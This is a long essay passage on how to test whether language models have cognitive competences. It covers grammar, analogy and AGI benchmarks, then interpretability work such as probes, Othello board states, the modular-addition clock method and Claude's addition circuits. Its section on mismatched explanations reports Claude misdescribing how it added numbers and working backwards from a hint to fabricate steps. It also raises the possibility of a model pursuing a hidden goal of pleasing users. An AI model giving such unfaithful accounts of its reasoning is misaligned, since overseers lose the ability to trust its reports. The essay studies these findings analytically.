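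Newer results support the idea that answering the question is a separate skill. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues asked models and people to rate how acceptable sentences were. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for a model with only 7 billion weights. It was only 0.39 for LLaVA-1.5, apparently because its developers had not trained it to follow prompts. But the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 assigned to the sentences had a correlation of more than 0.7 with people's ratings.

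### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). The largest model made almost no mistakes when the sentences left out the words "near the cabinet". When a three-word phrase like this was included, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, when the inner noun was singular and the nouns on either side were plural (as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds"). Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at recursion, the repeated nesting of one structure inside another. People had done better than chance in an earlier experiment, *Mechanisms for Handling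 Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), though with Italian sentences.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen therefore gave a later language model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences before each test. With two examples, a version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion weights did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people scored close to chance the first few times they met the hardest structures.

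The examples could have taught Chinchilla the rule, but two sentences contain very little information about English grammar, and less than the people's instructions did. One could check by using examples without any nesting. If these helped as much, the model would be learning from them what the task was, not how nesting works.

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) gave newer models a harder test, with 9,720 questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences were plausible, and the other half had the same structure but were implausible, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A model that works out the structure should do equally well on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on sentences with six nested clauses.

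| Questions | Plausible, no reasoning trace | Plausible, with trace | Implausible, no trace | Implausible, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 55.7 | 84.1 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 18.0 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 60.8 |

On the easy questions, such as "What did the waiter do?", Claude relied heavily on plausibility when it had to answer at once, but hardly at all when it could first produce a reasoning trace. This is evidence that the model used plausibility as a shortcut but could also do without it.

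Madhusudan and colleagues take the remaining errors on hard questions as a sign of a basic limit in how models process structure. But some of these questions are strange. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question is what the consequence of the dog's involvement was, and the expected answer is "none". A reader who understood the sentence perfectly might not guess that. The human comparison is also small, with 24 volunteers who each saw one sentence. On plausible sentences with one to four nested clauses, they answered 83, 67, 39 and 72 per cent of the questions correctly. These scores are too erratic to serve as a standard, but they do show that people make many errors.

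Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen (2025) that current models generally outperform people on linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to everything in a long context, whereas human memory is limited. If so, a model that handles nested sentences better than people do may have a better memory but no better grasp of grammar, since we attribute people's trouble with these sentences to the limits of their memory.

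### Letter strings and a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string problem, the test-taker sees a change, such as a b c to a b d, and has to make the matching change to i j k. The usual answer is i j l. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models could match or surpass the average person on this and several other kinds of analogy.

Critics suspected that the models relied on having seen the alphabet many times. A counterfactual task tests this by changing a familiar rule. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) argues that a model with a general method should do about as well on the changed task. GPT-4 and other models of the time beat chance on most such tasks, but the results suggested they relied partly on procedures specific to the familiar version.

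Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell applied the idea to letter strings in 2024. Suppose b and k swap places, so the alphabet begins a k c d e f g h i j b l. If a k c changes to a k d, then i j b should change to i j l. Someone using the ordinary alphabet would answer i j c. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people. The people did significantly better than any of the models, which got worse after even small changes to the alphabet.

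Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models can solve the new problems too. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb and colleagues attribute the failures to the need to count positions in a scrambled alphabet, which models of that period did unreliably unless they could run a computer program. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

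The counting explanation is plausible, but it does not cover everything Lewis and Mitchell found. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes another of their tests, in which the solver has to fill the blank in a grid of digits. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to another position made little difference to people, but the models did worse. This has no obvious connection with counting. A defender could say that language models continue text, so a blank at the end suits them best, but that is a separate explanation and needs its own evidence.

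Small models still have trouble with some of these problems in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models. After two examples, both models solved most problems in which the last letter moves one step forward, but those in which the first letter moves one step back were harder. On these, Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter. Larger systems can now write and run a program to count positions, so counting need not stop them from solving the scrambled version.

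### Human abilities as a yardstick

Other researchers measure machines against a list of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and grouping abilities according to how the scores vary together.

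| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
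| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A human standard is reasonable here because the question is whether a system matches a human. But the total score does not measure how much cognition a system has. A scrub jay would score close to zero because it cannot read, do algebra or answer questions about history, yet it remembers what it hid, where and how long ago.

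The grouping of abilities is also based on people. A person who scores very well in mathematics is unlikely to be completely unable to store new memories, but GPT-5 has this combination. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory's success with people cannot show that the adapted tests measure the same properties in machines, and that the weights given to the abilities are a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a total score can hide a serious weakness, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

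The paper explains that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Few people would reach it, so the gap between a machine's score and 100 may be larger than the gap between the machine and an ordinary graduate. Testing graduates on the same tasks would show how much larger.

The score of zero for storing memories depends on whether one tests the bare model or the language-model agent. The bare model keeps nothing from yesterday's conversation, but the agent could write a shopping list to a file and read it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they conceal a weakness. They argue that feeding a model ever longer records takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention, and fails when a task builds up weeks of context. These are claims about what the system can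 do, and researchers can test them by giving agents longer tasks. The objection would be mechanistic chauvinism if it rested only on the fact that people do not store memories in files.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want to replace rankings with a profile of how a system tends to behave, including how suggestible and how well calibrated it is. A well-calibrated system that gives many answers with 80 per cent confidence gets about 80 per cent of them right. This standard comes from probability theory, so it applies to both people and machines. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model can imitate cautious language, for instance by saying "I may be wrong", while remaining badly calibrated, so tests have to compare its stated confidence with how often it is right.

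### The *Nature* commentary

A commentary in *Nature* in 2026 argued that language models already have general intelligence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes its definition of general intelligence, "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. The commentary mainly argues that we should hold machines to the standard we use for people, who are neither perfect nor superhuman.

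Salvaggio objects that the reasoning is circular. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought, so such text cannot be evidence of thinking. A model that passes a law exam behaves as if it knows the law, but Salvaggio thinks it is a further inference to say that it does.

The first objection holds against tests of imitation, such as whether a judge mistakes a machine for a person, but is weaker when success does not depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same applies to a computer-checked mathematical proof.

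The second objection would be empty if no behaviour could ever count as knowing the law. But Salvaggio also says that current systems do not even behave as if they know it in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth, and lawyers could test that claim. It points to the main weakness of using exams, which is that a law exam is useful because people who pass it usually have other skills a lawyer needs, and this may not be true of machines. The commentary is right to ask no more of machines than of people, but the same mark is equally good evidence for both only if passing also predicts those skills in machines.

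### Tests from animal research

Experiments on animals cannot rely on verbal instructions or on what the subject has read. The Animal-AI environment adapts such experiments for AI agents, which have to find food among walls, ramps and other obstacles in a simulated three-dimensional arena. An experimenter can hide food behind a wall, see where the agent goes, and then change the colours, distances and layout to test whether a simpler rule explains its success. These tasks are also much harder to pass by remembering a text about the answer.

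But animal tests make incidental demands too. An agent in the arena has to see and steer, so a language model that steers badly might fail an object-permanence task as unfairly as the dogs did. A fairer version for the language-model agent might use files. A program could put a file in a temporary folder, move the folder to several places, leave the file in one of them and then show the agent the empty folder. An agent that keeps track of hidden things should search the places where the folder had been. The file version and the arena make different incidental demands, so success on both would be better evidence than success on either alone.

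### When to accept an excuse

If researchers can attribute every failure to an auxiliary factor, the claim that a machine has a competence becomes unfalsifiable. The definition of competence adds to this worry because it refers to "ideal conditions". Searle in the Chinese Room could answer any question in Chinese if he had the right rulebook and unlimited time, but we would not say that he had been competent in Chinese all along. The ideal conditions therefore cannot include giving the system the procedure it is supposed to have, and researchers should state beforehand how much time, computation and help they allow.

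An excuse for a model's failure is legitimate if it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Suppose a model solves letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet but fails with a scrambled one. Its defenders say that it understands the analogy but cannot count positions, while its critics say that it has only memorised the ordinary alphabet. Two further tests could tell these explanations apart.

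| Test | If the model only has trouble counting | If it has only memorised the alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | Pass | Pass |
| Scrambled alphabet | Fail | Fail |
| Counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, with no analogy | Fail | Could pass or fail |
| Scrambled alphabet with the positions already numbered | Pass | Fail |

If the model passes the counting test, or fails even when the positions are numbered, its defenders should give up this excuse, and they may replace it only with one they can also test. The experimenters should also give people the numbered version, so that people and the model get the same help.

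Results on CounterBench, a benchmark of questions about what would have happened if something had been different, show why such controls are necessary. *CounterBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o averaged 51.4 per cent, about chance, with one procedure and 89.4 per cent with another that led it through the problem in steps and had it check its work. One might conclude that the model already had the competence and only needed a better procedure to use it.

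*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that a lack of room to work is probably not the whole explanation. Two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored between 49 and 53 per cent when asked for one-word answers, and a moderate amount of reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. The step-by-step procedure may have supplied part of the method that the questions were supposed to test. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 79.1 per cent, which suggests that the questions contain regularities that predict the answers without any reasoning about causes. Passing CounterBench, or failing it with one-word answers, is therefore only weak evidence about whether a model can reason about causes.

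Behavioural controls of this kind can rule out many explanations, but only one at a time. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model.

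## Whether language models compute over internal representations

Researchers can look inside a language model far more easily than inside a brain, because they can record every number in the network and change any of them. On the classical account of cognition, they should look for representations, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner phones to ask her to fetch the children from school on her way home. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she comes home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road in turn or followed a rule that happens to work in her town, such as always turning right.

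### Three conditions

Yetman's two main conditions for a representation are that a state carries information about something and that the system uses that information. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set similar conditions for states in language-processing networks, but added a third, that the state can misrepresent the thing. Yetman rejects the third condition. His example is a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, but still works for a driver who stays on the highways. The example shows that a faulty representation need not lead to failure, but it does not show that a representation could be incapable of error, because the map is still wrong about the side streets.

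Millière and Buckner use a frog to explain why error matters. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in its brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. As with the miswired thermostat, the frog's state counts as mistaken only relative to what it is supposed to detect. Experiments can test whether a network carries and uses information, but whether its states can be wrong depends partly on a theory of what they are for.

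### Reading a state and changing it

To find out whether a network carries some piece of information, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). For example, they might run many sentences through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict from them whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe also predicts this correctly for new sentences, the activations at that layer carry the information.

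Even if a probe can extract information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. A powerful probe might also compute the information itself. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the activations of a network trained on a board game might record only the moves, while the probe learned the rules and worked out the position. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes, but these can miss information that the network is able to use, so a simple probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

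Probes can also detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model was processing a true or a false statement. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time on the original statements but much less often on negated versions, where some did worse than chance. They had apparently found something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

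Researchers can show that a model uses an internal state only by intervening on it. They change the state while leaving as much else as possible alone, and see whether the output changes as the state's supposed content predicts. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. They also suggest a test for misrepresentation. When a model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers could check whether a probe classifies the state as "plural", and then change the state to "singular". If the model then produces the right verb, this misrepresentation probably caused the mistake.

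A negative result is again harder to interpret, because networks often have several routes to the same answer. Disabling one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model was using it.

### Board positions in a network that learned Othello

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. At its best, it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. After retraining on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on the full range of games. It could not have copied its moves in the missing quarter from the training data.

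Li and colleagues' probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and others later found that even a linear probe, the simplest kind, could recover the board state if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When they altered the activations to turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

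This is good evidence for all three conditions. The altered state was false of the game in progress, and the network chose moves that fit the altered state. However, the network does not always depend on its representation of the board. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often selects a move before it has computed the position. Other researchers concluded that it relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on a single procedure. There is also no evidence that it plays out possible continuations in order to win, so it does not clearly use a model in Barbara Webb's sense.

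### Adding on a clock

In one case, researchers have worked out a network's whole method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned modular addition, the clock-like sums mentioned earlier. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a version in which the numbers wrap round at 113, but the method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps.

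1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. On the clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. It combines the two positions by means of the standard identities

   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

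The new cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the new position. The right answer scores 1, and the opposite hour scores −1.

The hours next to the right answer score 0.87, which is close to the right answer's score of 1. On a circle of 113 numbers, the neighbouring numbers would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, on which the numbers advance at different speeds, and adding up the scores. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such speeds. The table shows how the scores change when the clock has a second circle, on which each hour is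 a step of 150 degrees.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead of the right answer over its nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations, and confirmed the method by removing particular frequencies. People don't add hours on a clock by multiplying sines and cosines, but to deny that the network can add for that reason would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. There are only 12,769 sums of two numbers from 0 to 112, few enough to store in a table, but the network's method is general within that range, since it also gave the right answers to sums that were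 not in its training data.

The network first memorised the training sums. Its scores on new sums rose sharply only once training had removed most of the memorised answers that were interfering with the general method. The network was therefore closer to a lookup table early in training and closer to a calculator later.

Newer studies have found related methods in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned the sums from pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how a network learned modular multiplication, which had looked much messier. The network converts multiplication into addition with discrete logarithms. For example, if numbers wrap round at 7, the powers of 3, starting with the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Because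 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, adding 2 and 3 shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

Earlier researchers missed this method because they analysed the network with the mathematics that suits addition. A network can therefore seem to have no orderly representations when researchers analyse it with the wrong mathematics. We also cannot assume that every network uses the same method, because changing the training settings can produce a different one, even for addition.

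### How Claude adds 36 and 59

These small networks do only one thing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. The units in such a model typically respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" replace some of the original units. A feature is easier to interpret because it often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The researchers traced how features affect each other in the copy, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They then tested their explanations by changing the original model.

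When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Claude answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Claude's method of addition falls somewhere between the two adding machines described earlier. Like the column machine, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits and reuses them in larger sums. But it estimates the size of the answer instead of carrying. The researchers recorded how Claude's features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for "6 plus 9" responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, whatever their tens digits were.

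The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998. If Claude had simply memorised the reference, its prediction would not have changed in this way. Claude can also keep the result of a sum for later use. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it computes 9 but does not output it, because other features respond to the multiplication still to come.

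Language models use intermediate states for facts as well as numbers. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that Claude often picks a rhyme before it begins a line of verse. In one case it had picked "rabbit", and when they suppressed its state for that word at the end of the previous line, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". The state for "rabbit" represented a word that Claude had not yet written and helped determine the words leading up to it. This is some evidence that the state has the independence from the stimulus that Tim Bayne requires of concepts.

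Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. The copy of the model that they study is imperfect, and it does not explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Their results show that a language model sometimes computes over representations, but not how often.

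### Good predictions without the underlying law

The strongest contrary evidence concerns how much a model has to grasp to predict well. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, and Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

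They then trained the network further to state the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

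The test was arguably unfair in asking for a force that depends on the planet's own mass. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so a network that sees only paths has little chance of learning it. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions. The network had evidently not learned one law that it could apply to a new task. It could still have represented where the planets were and how they were moving, just as someone can catch a ball without knowing Newton's laws.

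Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on a representation of the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. They gave networks small made-up tasks in which each board was labelled 0 or 1. On a scale where 1 means always treating sequences with the same board alike, a network trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained network of the same design scored 0.708. Othello training raised the scores of several other designs, but none came close to 1.

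When a network had to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This need not conflict with the earlier experiments, in which changing a square changed the next move. A network can use information about the board to choose moves without being able to use it for anything else. Claude's "6 plus 9" feature is better evidence of the flexibility that people usually associate with thought, because Claude uses it for both sums and references.

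Shortcuts can be hard to distinguish from the capacity researchers are looking for. BERT, an earlier language model, learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether all its words appear in the other. By this rule, "the witness thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the witness". Yetman notes that such a rule may work well on one set of problems and fail on another. A model that uses it may well represent which words two sentences share, but this differs from representing whether one sentence follows from the other.

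### Explanations that do not match

When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced its internal computation, they found no sign of this method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of adding.

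In another case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps leading to that answer. Its written steps for the square root of 0.64, however, did match its internal computation. Millière and Buckner add that models can give better answers after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning traces, so a trace can help a model without recording a chain of reasoning.

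None of this is evidence against internal representations. Claude computed the sum internally even though it described the process wrongly, and fluent speakers of a language often cannot state the rules they follow either. But we should not treat a reasoning trace as a transcript of the model's computation. If the language-model agent writes that it suspects a certain file because of an error message, the message may or may not have led it there. Removing the message and running the agent again would be a better test than asking it.

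### What the states are about

If a model has a state that responds to text about horses and affects what it writes about them, that state could be about horses or only about the word "horse". Interventions cannot settle which, because the output would change in the same way in either case. Goldstein and Levinstein review the main theories of content and argue that language models meet the conditions of each.

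On **causal theories**, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, or at least whatever it carries information about. A model trained on text is connected to horses only through what people write, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the connection does not have to be direct. A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. But the chain from horses to the model has many links, including the writers' beliefs and the printed words, and a causal theory has to explain why the model's state is about horses rather than one of the later links. Perception raises the same problem, since light on the retina comes between a horse and the brain, so this is an objection to causal theories in general more than to language models.

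**Structural theories** compare a set of states to a map, whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the places they stand for. In a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 received 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with names from one part of the spectrum, then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, GPT-3 scored 36 per cent.

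This suggests that GPT-3 had learned how colours are related. But its success with the rotated colours shows the weakness of structural theories. The same pattern fitted two different pairings of names and colours, so structure alone does not determine which point on the map is red.

According to **functional theories**, a concept gets its meaning from its role in thought, especially from what one can infer from it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this idea to language models, and point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains plenty of evidence about these roles. Critics ask whether statistical associations between words amount to inferences. They also object that if every concept depends on all the others, changing one changes them all. Ned Block's version included links to perception and action, which a language model alone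 lacks, though an agent that reads files and runs programs has at least something similar.

**Teleological theories** appeal to function, so they explain most directly how a state can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive, and it still has that function when it fails. Training could give a network's states functions in a similar way. Goldstein and Levinstein note that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, while mutations are random, but they rightly consider this difference unimportant.

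Philosophers disagree about which stage of training could give a model's internal states a function that concerns the world. Predicting the next token seems to require only that these states track text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the relevant stage is posttraining, when developers reward answers for being accurate. If they are right, a model could have states about the world without a camera or a body, and adding a camera would not be enough to give it such states. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training on prediction may already be enough, because tracking the world helps a model predict what people write about it. An analogy with the heart supports their reply. Natural selection favoured survival, and it gave the heart the more specific function of pumping blood because that helps animals survive.

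The deeper difficulty is that a history of selection can fit several accounts of what a state represents. Toads catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Natural selection favoured this response because such things were usually flies, and theorists disagree about whether the toad's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Similarly, if a model is trained on ratings from people who always prefer true answers, we cannot tell from the ratings whether one of its states has the function of tracking the truth or of tracking what the raters believe.

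Training history can therefore determine what an internal state represents only as precisely as the training distinguishes between the possibilities. When developers reward an agent for code that runs, its success depends on what happens on the computer, regardless of what anyone believes. So an agent's states about files and programs may have clearer content than its states about horses.

One problem with the teleological view is that two networks with identical weights could differ in content if one had been trained and the other had come about by chance. Defenders of the view can accept this, but then they must say that content makes no difference to what the second network does.

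### Grounding without senses

Bender and Koller's octopus illustrates the grounding problem. So does someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words. Each of the theories above suggests a solution, but a text-only system would still have to infer what lies behind the text.

Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to the way scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) that used sequences generated by hidden processes. For example, someone behind a curtain might switch between a fair coin and a biased one and call out only "heads" or "tails". A good listener could keep track of how likely it is that the biased coin is in use. Networks trained only to predict the next symbol in such sequences developed internal states that corresponded to these probabilities. The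 states also contained information about symbols after the next one.

This weakens the claim that learning from symbols can only teach a system about symbols. It does not show that a language model has formed the right hypotheses about horses, which are much more complicated than two coins. The grounding problem also matters less for models that accept images, since horses can affect those models through photographs as well as words.

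### From representations to beliefs

Even if a model represents the world, it may not have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representations is strong, but doubt that language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will normally take an umbrella, put on a coat or wait indoors. If slightly rewording a prompt makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say what the model believes or wants.

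They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers differ because it does not always say what it believes. If the first reply is right, beliefs and desires are very short-lived, though they could still explain what happens within a conversation. The second needs independent evidence, because a hidden goal of pleasing people could explain almost any answer.

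Agents that write software strengthen the case that language models have dispositions to act, because they make and revise plans. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, because users set the goals, the agents start each session without memories of the last, and training, instructions and prompts may favour different behaviour. A memory store would address the lack of memory. The possible conflict between training, instructions and prompts is the most serious problem, because it leaves open whether an agent has a single set of goals.

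This doubt affects the conservative sense of cognition, which requires beliefs, more than the classical account. A system can compute over representations without having beliefs, as the clock network presumably does. Goldstein and Levinstein propose studying how a model's strategies in games change when researchers vary the prompt. Researchers could do the same with the language-model agent by describing one software fault in several ways. If the agent pursued the same goal by whatever means each description allowed, that would be evidence of a stable disposition. If irrelevant details of the wording changed its goal, it would be better to credit it with representations of the fault than with a desire to fix it.
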